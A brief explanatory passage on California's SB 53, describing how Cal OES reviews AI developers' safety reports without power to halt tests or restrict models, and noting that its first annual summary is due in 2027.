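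SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the reports developers send, but gives it no power to stop a test or restrict a model. If a serious report leads to no action, the most likely reason will be that Cal OES lacks the power to act, unless it forwards the report to an agency that can. It is too early to know how often that will happen, because Cal OES does not have to publish its first annual summary until 2027.
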